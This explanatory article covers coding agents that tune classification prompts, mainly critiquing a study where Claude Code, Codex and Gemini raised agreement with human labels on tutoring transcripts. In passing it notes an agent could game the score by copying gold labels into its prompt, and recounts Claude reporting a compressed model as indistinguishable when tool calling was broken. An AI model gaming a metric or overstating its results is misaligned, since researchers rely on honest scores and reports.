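# Automated machine-learning research by coding agents: cost, human oversight and failures in prompt engineering

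## How a coding agent runs experiments and improves a prompt

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that can read and edit files, run programs and act on the results. Programmers mostly use coding agents to write software, but the agents can also run experiments. In 2026, researchers began giving agents a dataset, a score and a file to edit, and leaving them to raise the score. Instead of code, the file can contain plain English instructions that tell a second language model how to sort text into categories.

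In *From Tool to Teammate*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code to improve a prompt for labelling transcripts of university students talking to a mathematics tutoring chatbot. One cycle went roughly as follows. GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, read 80 sessions and labelled how each student responded to the chatbot's guidance: Engage (keeps working), Escalate (pushes for more direct help) or Switch (drops the problem for something unrelated). Claude Code compared these labels with those the human coders had settled on and found that many disagreements involved phrases like "I don't know". The prompt defined Escalate so broadly that it could include confused students, whom the human coders had consistently labelled Engage. Claude Code rewrote the rule so that confusion counted as Engage unless the student also demanded the answer. GPT-5.2 then labelled the sessions again,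 and agreement with the human labels on this question rose from 0.64 to 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

GPT-5.2, the classifier, assigns labels by following a labelling prompt that Claude Code, the agent, edits. Claude Code labels nothing itself. GPT-5.2 itself does not change from one cycle to the next, so whatever the agent learns from the human labels can reach the classifier only through the text of the prompt. This is convenient because a person can read that text.

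An agent loop is the repeated cycle of proposing a change, running it, scoring it, and keeping or undoing it. Each pass produces a numbered version of the prompt (v0, v1 and so on). The scripts, files, permissions and error reports around the agent are called its harness.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Many people call such a loop "autoresearch", after a small repository that Andrej Karpathy published in March 2026. Karpathy was a founding employee of OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla. In his loop, the agent tries to improve the training of a small language model, a task that doesn't involve labelling. It may edit only one file, about 630 lines of Python that contain the model and its training procedure. It may not edit the file that prepares the data and computes the score. The human edits a third file, which holds the agent's instructions in ordinary prose.

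In each experiment the agent changes the training code and trains the model for a fixed time, five minutes in the published version. A script then reports how many bits the trained model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text kept aside for testing. If the number falls, the model has improved, and the agent commits the change to the project's history. Otherwise the agent reverts the change and tries something else. The fixed time keeps the comparison fair, because no change can improve the result merely by letting the model train for longer. A change that slows each training step leaves time for fewer steps, so it must improve the model enough to outweigh that loss.

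Karpathy let the agent run for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes worth keeping, according to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026). Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. The newsletter *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent had done its tuning on a small model, so the speedup on the larger one is the more informative result.

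Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that have long tuned models by automated trial and error. Karpathy replied, in remarks Kahn quotes, that those methods were far weaker than his approach, in which a language model writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. Evidence from that spring partly supports the critics. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared the two approaches on Karpathy's task. The code-editing agent was the only purely language-model method that could compete with classical search, but it did not beat the best classical methods, even when it used a stronger model.

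Newer models have done much better at loops of this kind, though. For *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the company Prime Intellect ran 153 autonomous attempts, with 18 models, to speed up the training of another small language model. GPT-5.5 closed 8.1% of the gap to the human record, and Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% over 8.7 days of agent time. The harness may matter too. Kimi K3 closed 52.2% of the gap in one harness and 45.8% in another, although those runs also differed in length. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) notes that a purpose-built harness can make an agent more reliable, but also makes it hard to tell how much of the result is due to the agent.

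The method is easy to apply to other tasks. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reduces it to a frozen dataset, a frozen metric and one editable file, and argues that it suits any task with a fast score that a script can compute. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used an agent to speed up Liquid, the company's twenty-year-old template engine. After about 120 experiments, Liquid ran 53% faster on the benchmark. The programmer Simon Willison thinks this would have been impossible without the project's 974 unit tests, small programs that check whether the software still works correctly. Without these tests, an agent could speed up the engine with changes that break it.

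Willison (2026) also describes a case with less thorough checks. Dan Woods had Claude Code run 90 experiments to fit a very large language model onto a laptop, partly by storing much of the model at very low numerical precision. Claude wrote that, on the evaluations it had run, the output was indistinguishable from that of a more precise version. Woods later found that the compressed model could no longer call external tools properly, and went back to the higher precision. A labelling prompt is closer to this second case, because it is checked only by measuring how well its labels agree with a set of human labels, rather than by a suite of 974 tests.

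### Earlier ways of searching for a prompt

Researchers automated the search for good prompts well before coding agents could do it. The methods differ mainly in how much information they give the model that writes the prompts.

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) presented APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer) in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. They showed a model a handful of inputs with their correct outputs and asked what instruction could have produced them. They collected many candidate instructions, scored each on a random part of the training data, kept the top few and scored those again. The model could also write variations on these top instructions, but this step added little. The winning instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks of one test collection.

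OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) adds a history of earlier prompts and their scores, sorted from worst to best. At each step the model receives this history and a few sample problems, then writes new prompts intended to score higher. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, used it on grade-school mathematics problems with Google's PaLM 2-L. The model solved 34.0% of the problems with no instruction, 71.8% with the well-known phrase "Let's think step by step", and 80.2% with OPRO's "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". The gain from the first phrase to the second is large, but nobody could have predicted it from reading them, and the scores don't explain it.

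DSPy mostly changes the examples in a prompt instead of its wording. The user writes a short program that specifies the inputs and outputs of each language-model call, and supplies some training inputs and a metric. A compiler runs the program, collects the runs that pass the metric, and puts them into the prompt as worked demonstrations. In *DSPy*, Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) raised GPT-3.5's score on mathematics word problems from 33% to 82% by combining these demonstrations with better-structured programs.

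GEPA comes closest to what a coding agent does. It runs the current prompt on a small batch of tasks and saves the model's reasoning, its outputs and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. A language model reads this record, identifies which part of the prompt led to the failures, and rewrites it. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, it joins a pool of candidates. GEPA chooses which prompt to revise next from those that are best on at least one task, instead of always using the one with the best average, so that it keeps exploring other approaches after an early success. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *GEPA* that the method did 6% better on average across six tasks than GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

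Chen and colleagues say their approach differs from APE, OPRO and DSPy because a coding agent analyses errors and explains its changes, whereas the older methods optimize a metric "through opaque search". That is a fair description of those three, but GEPA already analyses errors in words.

A coding agent mostly adds freedom compared with GEPA, whose designers fixed in advance what the reflecting model sees and when. The agent can open the data files, write a script that counts disagreements by category, check whether the errors are concentrated in long sessions, or discover that half the "errors" are answers in a format the scoring script can't parse. It can also attach a written reason to each edit, and a researcher who knows the subject can read that reason and reject the change. But a good reason does not make the edit right, and the same freedom gives the agent more ways to go wrong.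 For example, if it can open the file of human labels, it can copy answers from it into the prompt.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Everything in the loop depends on the score. Plain agreement, the share of items on which the classifier and the human coders chose the same category, is a poor score for labels because some categories are much more common than others.

Suppose human coders labelled 60 of 80 sessions Engage and the other 20 Escalate. A prompt that makes the classifier answer Engage every time, regardless of what the students wrote, will agree with the humans on 60 sessions, or 75%.

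Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each category. As *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains, p_e is the sum, over all categories, of the share of items one labeller put in that category multiplied by the share the other put there. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

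The humans used Engage for 75% of sessions and Escalate for 25%. The lazy prompt produced Engage for every session. So p_e = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. This equals p_o, so κ = 0.

A better prompt might get 55 of the 60 Engage sessions and 15 of the 20 Escalate sessions right, so it agrees with the humans on 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. The classifier uses Engage 60 times and Escalate 20 times, just as they did, so p_e = 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, and κ = 0.25 / 0.375, or about 0.67. Plain agreement has risen by 12.5 percentage points, while κ has risen from 0 to about 0.67.

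There are also so few sessions that κ drops from 0.67 to 0.63 if the classifier gets one more Escalate session wrong. A difference of a few hundredths between two versions of a prompt can therefore be due to a single student.

κ also does not measure the quality of the human labels. If the coders all misread their codebook (the written definitions of the categories) in the same way, a classifier that repeats their mistake will score higher than one that avoids it.

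### Development sets, held-out sets and overfitting

The development set is the labelled items whose score and errors the agent sees while it works. Chen and colleagues call theirs a validation set, as many papers do. Because the agent writes rules to fix the errors it reads on these items, the score on them will overstate how well the prompt works. A rule may capture something true of students in general, or it may fit only a single odd session, in which case whatever it added to the score will vanish on new data. Researchers can detect this problem, called overfitting, with a held-out set of labelled items that play no part in the agent's work or in choosing a version. The second condition is easy to break. For example, a researcher who checks the held-out score to decide between v7 and v8 is using the held-out set as development data.

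Overfitting is sometimes visible in the prompt itself. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) used GEPA to tune the prompt of an agent that does command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after a first round of tasks and to 195 after a second. Much of the new text was named lessons about individual tasks, and some of it appeared to hardcode their details. The paper also reports that tuning on some tasks hurt performance on others (negative transfer).

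In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026), four agents improved an algorithm for a factory-scheduling problem. On 180 larger test cases, their versions fell short of the reference solutions by 0.45% to 1.08% on average, compared with 2.05% for the original human design. But on another problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, the agent that ranked first in training came last in testing. Development scores can therefore reflect real improvement without showing which agent's algorithm will do best in testing.

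This leaves three practical questions for a researcher with many transcripts to label. The first is how much researcher time and money a run takes, including the fees for two language models. The second is what human review adds. Karpathy's agent worked unattended, while Chen and colleagues had a researcher review the changes and sometimes reject them. Review is slower and only worth doing if the reviewer catches errors that would otherwise get through. The third and hardest question is whether a higher score means better labels.

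## Preparing the codebook, the human labels and the data

An agent can only raise agreement with the labels it gets, so a researcher should finish six steps before starting one:

1. Write a codebook that defines each category and covers the hard cases.
2. Train at least two coders on sample items.
3. Have them label the same items independently.
4. Measure their agreement, category by category where the numbers allow.
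5. Settle the disagreements and write down the reasons.
6. Divide the labelled items into a development set and a held-out set.

Chen and colleagues had 659 sessions from an undergraduate course in discrete mathematics, collected over two semesters. The course's chatbot gave hints and guiding questions instead of answers, and students used it voluntarily while doing homework. The median session had six exchanges. Each session gets one label on each of three dimensions:

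| Dimension | Categories | Agreement between the two coders (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Student intent | Answer-Seeking (mainly wants the answer); Help-Seeking (wants to understand); Other (off-topic, technical or ambiguous) | 0.78 |
| Topic type | Conceptual (definitions, theorems, concepts); Procedural (how to solve a problem or apply a technique) | 0.73 |
| Follow-up type | Engage (keeps working, asks questions or expresses confusion); Escalate (explicitly asks for more direct help); Switch (drops the problem for an unrelated topic) | 0.70 |

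### Writing definitions that a stranger could apply

A category's name is rarely enough to determine which cases belong in it. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, compared four codebooks that political scientists use to find protests in news reports. One requires at least three participants while another has no minimum, and they also differ on whether to include violence by the protesters. A report of angry youths smashing shop windows is therefore a protest in some datasets and not in others, and neither answer is wrong. When an instruction is vague, human coders tend to ask whether, say, labour strikes count. A language model usually returns a plausible label without asking, so the researcher doesn't learn that the definition has a gap.

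*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) suggests a codebook format that works for both people and models. Each entry has a label, a one-sentence definition, notes on what belongs and what doesn't, and an example of each with an explanation. In the entry for "riot", neither side can be a state force, so students fighting the police are labeled "violent political demonstration".

Trained coders often know more than their codebook contains. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook for statements in which European politicians claim credit or shift blame. After several rounds of training, its original coders reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's α, another measure of agreement corrected for chance. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43, probably because much of what the original coders agreed on was never written down.

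Something similar seems to have happened in the tutoring study. Chen and colleagues write that their original codebook lacked the rule that confusion counts as Engage, and that they discovered it through the agent's error analysis. But they also write that the coders needed long discussions in training to separate confusion from frustrated requests for answers. The coders had probably agreed on the rule in those discussions, while GPT-5.2 had only the written codebook. A quick way to find such gaps is to have someone who missed the training use the codebook to label twenty or thirty items.

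### Do classifiers follow the definitions?

Better codebooks raise scores. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) gave four open models news reports and asked what one political actor had done to another. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of a category's items that a model finds with the share of the model's labels for that category that are correct. Average F1 over 15 categories rose from 0.457 with the category names alone to 0.633 with definitions, examples and rules for commonly confused pairs.

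Reversing the order of the codebook's entries, without changing their wording, changed 21% of the labels. Accuracy barely changed, from 0.619 to 0.625, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed the changed labels.

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) put definitions under the wrong label names, so that the definition of a march might appear under "rally". A classifier that followed the definitions would change its labels to match. On reports of US protests, the model Mistral-7B did so for 11% of texts and kept the original label for 56%. Further training on human labels made models give the original labels more often but did not reliably make them follow the definitions.

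These models were small, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and far weaker than GPT-5.2. The swapped names are also a strange instruction that might confuse a person. So I would not assume that current models ignore definitions this often, but the same problem could arise in the tutoring data, because a student who writes "I'm lost" isn't obviously "engaged" in everyday English. Researchers can test for this by renaming the categories A, B and C and running the classifier again. Tai and Li did this with two codebooks, found no sign that misleading names were causing the errors, and concentrated on the written rules.

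### Labelling, agreement and consensus

The two coders in the tutoring study were undergraduates with tutoring experience. They met twice with a PhD researcher to practise on sample sessions and discuss edge cases. Then they independently labelled 80 sessions, sampled at random and balanced for length and topic. The first author resolved every disagreement with them and recorded the reasoning, and the resulting consensus labels are the gold labels.

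Chen and colleagues report human agreement for each dimension, which is more useful than a single number but can still hide poor agreement on one category. For example, coders could agree well on Engage and Escalate but poorly on Switch. A researcher can check for this by computing κ for each category against all the others combined.

The paper also gives an overall human κ of 0.89, higher than the κ for any of the three dimensions. This could happen if the team pooled all 240 labels into one list, because a topic label can never match an intent label by chance, so chance agreement would fall. For example, if chance agreement is 0.6 and κ is 0.74 on every dimension, the coders agree on about 90% of labels. Pooling the labels leaves that agreement unchanged but lowers chance agreement to 0.2, which raises κ to 0.87.

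The abstract compares a classifier κ of 0.78 on held-out sessions with a human κ of 0.78. The human κ covers only student intent, but the classifier's appears to be an overall score, and the overall human κ is 0.89. It is safer to compare people and classifiers one dimension at a time.

### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

Agreement between human coders is a useful reference point for the classifier, but it is not the "natural ceiling" that Chen and colleagues call it. A classifier can exceed it without judging better than the coders, because human agreement compares two people who both make mistakes, while the classifier is compared with consensus labels, from which discussion has removed many of those mistakes.

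If a question has two equally common answers and two coders are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, they will agree on 82% of items (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%), for a κ of 0.64. If discussion then settles every disagreement correctly, the consensus is wrong only on the 1% of items where both coders were wrong. A classifier that is also right 90% of the time, with errors independent of theirs, will agree with this consensus on about 89% of items, for a κ of 0.78. That is 0.14 higher than the coders' κ with each other, although the classifier is only as accurate as each coder.

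Real consensus labels are not this clean, and coders tend to make the same mistakes on hard items. But the classifier's score can also be higher because the agent reads the consensus labels on the development set and writes rules to match them, which neither coder could do. Those labels also reflect how the first author reads the hard cases, and a prompt can reproduce one person's habits. A fairer comparison would score a third trained coder, who took no part in the consensus, against the same held-out labels as the classifier.

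Low agreement between human labelers usually means that the categories overlap or the codebook is vague. Researchers should fix these problems before paying an agent to work on the prompt.

### When standards change during the work

People often work out what they want by reading examples. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this criteria drift. In the study, nine people who build products with language models graded a model's attempts to extract named entities from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them, for example, first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier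 grades.

It is normal to add a criterion for an unforeseen case, but loosening one after seeing what the model does is more worrying, because the standard may be shifting to accept the model's mistakes. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the criteria depended on which outputs people had seen. But their study was small and used only one task, and criteria have more room to drift when people grade free-form output than when they choose between Engage and Escalate.

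In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two experts on tutoring transcripts met weekly for six months to label data, argue and revise their codebook. The team then went back to the earliest draft, had six language models label 6,595 new utterances with it, and picked out cases where the models disagreed strongly. Experts labelled a selection of these and explained their choices, and a language model used the explanations to revise the draft. Classifiers using the revised draft matched the experts' consensus on 64.9% of test items, compared with 57.8% for classifiers using the six-month codebook. Two automatic prompt optimizers that had no gold labels scored lower than the original draft.

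The result suggests that experts' time is best spent explaining decisions on hard cases. It doesn't show that the six months were wasted, because the experts who wrote the explanations already knew the task.

This is a problem for an agent loop because the gold labels stay fixed. If the researcher's standard changes after v6, the κ of v7 still measures agreement with the old standard, and the agent will keep rewriting the prompt to fit it. It is better to let most of the drift happen before labelling. Coders can read a draft prompt's output on a few dozen sessions outside the sample they will label, and revise the codebook until they have no new questions when they read more sessions. Then they label the sample and freeze the labels.

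If the standard changes later, the coders should relabel the affected items in both the development and held-out sets, without seeing the classifier's answers. The researcher must also rescore the earlier versions, because κ values computed against different labels are not comparable. The confusion rule in the tutoring study required no relabeling or rescoring, because only the wording was missing.

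### An exact score on debatable labels

A score can be exact even when the labels behind it are debatable. *Stop Burning Tokens* (Schäfer, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Code improved a prompt for sorting scientific preprints into ten subject categories. The classifier was GPT-5.4 nano, a small, cheap model, and the gold label was the primary category chosen by each paper's author. The agent studied errors on 200 papers and kept a change only if accuracy rose on another 100. A further 300 papers were withheld from the agent until the end.

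Accuracy started at 68%. The agent examined 64 errors, found the categories that the classifier most often confused, and rewrote the prompt, which raised accuracy to 78%. Accuracy reached 83% by the fourth iteration, but later versions levelled off at around 80%, below the 92% target. Accuracy on the 300 test papers was 80.2%. (No whole number of correct answers gives that figure, since 240 would give 80.0% and 241 would give 80.3%.) The agent mostly added rules for choosing between similar categories and examples of confused pairs, although Schäfer had expected it to describe each category.

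Schäfer attributes the plateau partly to the labels. An author whose paper fits two categories has to pick one, and the dataset doesn't record why. A classifier that picks the other is marked wrong, even though its choice is reasonable. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not separate the effect of the labels from the limits of a small model. Having two experts relabel a sample of the remaining errors would have helped to separate them.

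More broadly, she advises bringing in domain experts before automating anything, so that they can write examples, review outputs together, and explain why two similar cases get different decisions. A few months earlier, Lotte (2026), at the same company, had similarly concluded in *We Used Autoresearch on Our AI Skill* that what the agent is told to optimize matters more than the optimizer. The company, Langfuse, sells tools for monitoring and evaluating language-model applications, so it benefits if customers believe this. The preprint experiment also did not compare results with and without experts. Better support for involving experts comes from He and colleagues' study of tutoring transcripts.

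### How labelling errors change research conclusions

Researchers usually want labels in order to answer a further question, such as whether students demanded answers more often in the spring than in the autumn. A classifier with a respectable κ can still get this wrong. Suppose that 20% of sessions in each semester are really Escalate, and that the classifier labels all of these correctly but also assigns Escalate to half of the sessions in which a student is confused but doesn't demand an answer. If such sessions make up 10% of the autumn total and 30% of the spring total, the measured Escalate rate will rise from 25% to 35%, even though the true rate hasn't changed.

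Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a model's labels lead to a different statistical conclusion from human labels. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts per task, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from small models about half the time. These figures average the rate of false alarms where the human labels showed no effect and the rate of missed or reversed effects where they showed one. Errors were most common for results close to the threshold of statistical significance.

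The study tested models up to GPT-4o, and current ones should do better. Two other findings are less likely to become outdated. The risk had no correlation with how well human coders agreed, so a high human κ doesn't guarantee a low risk. A researcher who wanted a particular answer could also usually get it, because for 94% of hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. An agent that tries twenty versions of a prompt therefore shouldn't see the hypothesis, and the researcher should settle on a version before testing the hypothesis.

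Differences between prompts explained less than 1% of the variation in risk. That may understate what an agent can do, since many of the prompts were paraphrases and none were developed by repeatedly studying errors and adding rules.

Human labels can partly correct the final estimate. In the simplest method, the researcher takes the classifier's rate over all sessions and subtracts its average error on a random sample with human labels. If the classifier labels 30% of all sessions Escalate and overstates the rate by 5 percentage points on the sample, the corrected estimate is 25%. The sample must come from held-out data, because the agent has tuned the prompt to reduce errors on the development set. Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections reduced false alarms but could greatly increase the number of real effects missed. The corrections also carry over any fault in the human labels.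 Halterman and Keith show in simulations that if the codebook leaves out part of the concept, neither a more accurate classifier nor a statistical correction removes the resulting bias.

### How many items each category needs

A rare category like Switch might make up 5% of sessions, so a random sample of 80 would contain about four examples of it. If the classifier gets three of them right, it has found 75%, but one more mistake would lower that to 50%. The table shows how slowly the uncertainty shrinks as the sample grows, for a classifier that finds about three quarters of a category.

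| Items in the category | Found by the classifier | 95% confidence interval | Random sessions needed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 19% to 99% | 80 |
| 20 | 15 | 51% to 91% | 400 |
| 50 | 38 | 62% to 87% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 75 | 65% to 83% | 2,000 |

Splitting the 80 sessions into 60 for development and 20 held out makes this worse, because the agent then sees about three examples of the category and the test contains about one. A purely random split leaves none in the held-out set 31% of the time. Chen and colleagues chose groups of 20 sessions for cross-validation because groups of eight could easily have had no cases of Switch or Other.

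Older advice called for larger samples. *Prompt Selection Matters* (Abraham, Arnal and Marie, 2025) suggests a few hundred to a few thousand labelled messages for optimizing a prompt, plus a separate labelled set for testing it. Finding what is wrong with a prompt takes fewer labelled items than measuring how well it performs. When Tai and Li repeatedly drew 20 items per category from one of their development sets, the same category came out weakest in 96% of draws. For the held-out set, they aimed for about 100 items per category.

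They could sample by category because their documents already had labels. In a new project, a 5% category would have only about 33 examples in all 659 tutoring sessions, so no sample could supply 50. The team could merge the category with another or make no claims about it. It could also run a draft classifier over the 579 unlabelled sessions and have coders label the ones it flags. This finds rare cases with less labelling, but it misses cases the classifier doesn't recognize. It also changes how common each category is in the labelled data, which changes κ. The flagged sessions therefore belong in the development set, and the held-out set should stay a random sample.

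## Running the loop: a study of tutoring dialogues

Chen and colleagues ran four experiments on their 80 labelled sessions. In the first, one agent worked with a researcher. In the second, three agents did the same job separately. The last two experiments repeated that comparison with other classifiers. The full paper appeared in March 2026, and a shorter version with some corrections and omissions followed in June at the Educational Data Mining conference.

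The results of these four experiments are all development-set scores. When the team later tested the agents' prompts on sessions not used for tuning, κ was much lower.

### The algorithm

The researcher supplies the codebook, the labelled sessions, a starting prompt and a script that computes κ. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The classifier labels all 80 sessions with the current prompt, at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers.
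2. The script compares these labels with the gold labels and computes κ.
3. The agent reads the sessions where the two differ and looks for patterns.
4. The agent proposes changes to the prompt and gives a reason for each, based on theories of how students seek help.
5. A researcher reviews the proposals and approves the valid ones.
6. The approved changes go into the prompt, which becomes the next version.
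7. The loop repeats until κ levels off or the agent reaches a maximum number of versions.
8. The researcher takes the version with the highest κ, which need not be the last one.

Karpathy's agent keeps or reverts a change after seeing its score. In the tutoring study, the researcher approves a change because the reason for it is good, before anyone knows how it affects κ. The next pass starts from the new version even if the score has fallen, so a harmful edit stays in the prompt until the agent or the researcher notices and removes it.

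For step 7, the March version suggests stopping when two consecutive versions each change κ by less than 0.02. That threshold is small for 80 sessions, where a single Escalate session can move κ by 0.04. The June version drops the rule and runs the loop a set number of times.

Step 8 inflates the winning score because the team uses the same 80 sessions to improve the prompt, choose the version and report its κ. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) reserves fresh labels for reporting the final score.

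### Experiment 1: one agent, 21 versions

Claude Code edited the prompt and GPT-5.2 labelled the sessions. Over 21 versions, overall κ barely changed, rising from 0.77 to 0.78.

Follow-up type, the dimension on which the human coders agreed least, improved more. The March version reports the gain as 0.59 to 0.68 in one place and 0.64 to 0.73 in another, while the June version has only the first pair. Either way the gain is 0.09, or about two or three sessions. The human coders' κ was 0.70, so the classifier ended just below them by the first pair and just above them by the second. The second pair may describe only the rewrite of the confusion rule, in which case other prompt versions lost some of that edit's gain.

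One dimension gained 0.09, but the overall score gained only 0.01. If the overall score is a plain average of the three dimensions, intent and topic must have lost about 0.06 combined. This can easily happen when one prompt covers all three questions, because a new rule about follow-ups also changes the text the classifier reads when it judges intent. Anyone running such a loop should check every dimension after each edit, including those the agent wasn't trying to change.

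### Experiment 2: three agents start from scratch

Chen and colleagues then gave the job to OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini agent and Claude Code. Each got the codebook, the 80 labelled sessions, the scoring script, the same minimal prompt and an instruction to "maximize Cohen's Kappa". None could see the others' work. GPT-5.2 did the labelling for all three so that the scores would not mix skill at writing prompts with skill at labelling.

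Each agent produced eleven versions, v0 to v10. The table shows each agent's best version and, for comparison, the agreement between the two human coders. The averages are simple means of the three dimensions.

| | Best version | Intent κ | Topic κ | Follow-up κ | Average | Reported overall κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | v7 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Gemini | v9 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
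| Claude Code | v5 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Human coders | – | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

Follow-up type had the most room to improve. It started at about 0.45 to 0.55 for all three agents. Codex reached 0.83 at v7, when it narrowed the definition of Switch and told the classifier to answer Engage by default.

Claude Code reached a follow-up κ of 0.88 by v5, starting from a minimal prompt. This is hard to reconcile with Experiment 1, where the same agent and classifier reached 0.68 or 0.73 over 21 versions. A short prompt may be easier to improve than one that already has many rules, or the instruction to maximize κ may have made the agent fit the 80 sessions more closely. The researchers had also learned about the confusion rule by then and could have passed it on through the codebook. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether any of these explains the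 higher κ.

### Why the overall score is higher than all its parts

Codex scored 0.84, 0.85 and 0.83 on the three dimensions but 0.93 overall, which is too high to be an average of the three. The overall score is also higher than all three dimension scores in every other row of the table, including the human one. In Experiment 1, however, the overall score lies within the range of the separate dimensions. The March version doesn't explain the calculation. In June, Chen and colleagues added that the human figure "was computed over composite labels", but they didn't define a composite label.

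Pooling all 240 labels into one list, which could explain the high human score, would explain the agents' scores too. It cuts chance agreement to a third of its former value. If the average κ is k, and chance agreement is p on every dimension, then labels disagree at a rate of (1 − k)(1 − p), and the pooled score is

κ = 1 − (1 − k)(1 − p) / (1 − p/3)

With p = 0.66, this formula gives 0.93, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89, exactly the four overall scores in the table. It also matches the overall scores of the three later versions of Codex's prompt for which the March paper gives all the scores. A p of 0.66 is also realistic, since it would arise if the most common category in each dimension covered about four fifths of the sessions.

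The composite is much more likely to be pooled than based on one combined label per session, such as "Help-Seeking, Procedural, Engage". With combined labels, an error in one dimension makes the whole label wrong, so κ would normally be lower than for the separate dimensions unless the errors fell on the same few sessions.

If that is right, an overall κ of 0.93 means about 13 wrong labels out of 240, and 0.91 means about 17. The best and worst agents were about four labels apart, while the human coders disagreed with each other on about 21. The agents differed more clearly in their F1 scores, which were 0.91 for Gemini, 0.88 for Codex and 0.79 for Claude Code.

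The team probably calculated the 0.78 in Experiment 1 and the 0.93 in Experiment 2 differently, so the two shouldn't be compared. The June version at least avoids one mismatch by comparing overall scores only with the human 0.89 and each dimension's score only with the human κ for that dimension.

### Gemini's two follow-up scores

The March version gives Gemini's follow-up κ as 0.87 in the results but 0.53 in a later discussion of prompt styles. The discussion uses the lower figure to support the claim that explicit rules work better than loose guidance. Codex wrote ordered rules and got 0.83, whereas Gemini told the classifier to consider the context and whether the student seemed frustrated, and "plateaued" at 0.53.

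The argument fails if the higher figure is correct, because Gemini's 0.87 beats Codex's 0.83 and nearly equals Claude Code's 0.88. Claude Code and Codex had almost the same rules. The 0.53 may come from an early version, since it lies within the range where all three agents started. If Gemini later replaced its loose guidance with firm rules, as the account of its progress up to v9 suggests, the comparison could still be right about the styles but wrong about Gemini.

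In the June version, Chen and colleagues leave out the 0.53 but still write that the strongest prompts tended to use ordered decision rules, especially for follow-up type. Ordered rules make sense for a classifier that has to choose between three categories, but these scores are weak evidence that they help. A direct test would compare the same definitions written as ordered rules and as general guidance, using the same sessions for both.

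Both versions cite a repository of prompts, logs and scoring scripts, but they give different addresses for it. If the repository includes the classifier's labels for each session, anyone could recompute the overall κ and Gemini's follow-up score in a few minutes.

### What it means that the agents agreed

The three agents arrived at similar rules for follow-up type:

- Switch applies only when the student moves to a truly unrelated topic.
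- Escalate requires an explicit request for the answer.
- Engage is the default whenever the dialogue continues, even if the student is confused.

Chen and colleagues call this convergence their most striking finding and think it suggests that the method "identifies genuine patterns rather than agent-specific artifacts". The claim about artifacts is fair. If only Codex had found these rules, they might have reflected a quirk of Codex. Since agents from three companies found them, another capable agent would probably find them too.

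But the agents had nearly everything else in common. They read the same 80 sessions, with the same gold labels, and corrected the mistakes of the same classifier. If the labels repeat a mistake across several sessions, three competent agents will all learn it and agree on the wrong answer.

*CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The team tuned prompts for labelling conversations between people and AI companions. Two trained coders had rated how intimate each message was, and had agreed on only 34.8% of them. The team left the disagreements unresolved, tuned one prompt on each coder's labels, and scored both prompts against both sets of labels on 35 messages not used for tuning.

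| Prompt tuned on | Agreement with coder A | Agreement with coder B |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A's labels | 75.2% | 41.0% |
| Coder B's labels | 51.4% | 71.4% |

Both cases used the same codebook, messages, optimizer and starting prompt, so the difference comes from the labels. In the team's main experiment, the untuned prompt's labels matched coder B's on about 55% of messages. Tuning on coder A's labels seems to have made the classifier worse at applying B's reading of the codebook, although the test messages differed slightly.

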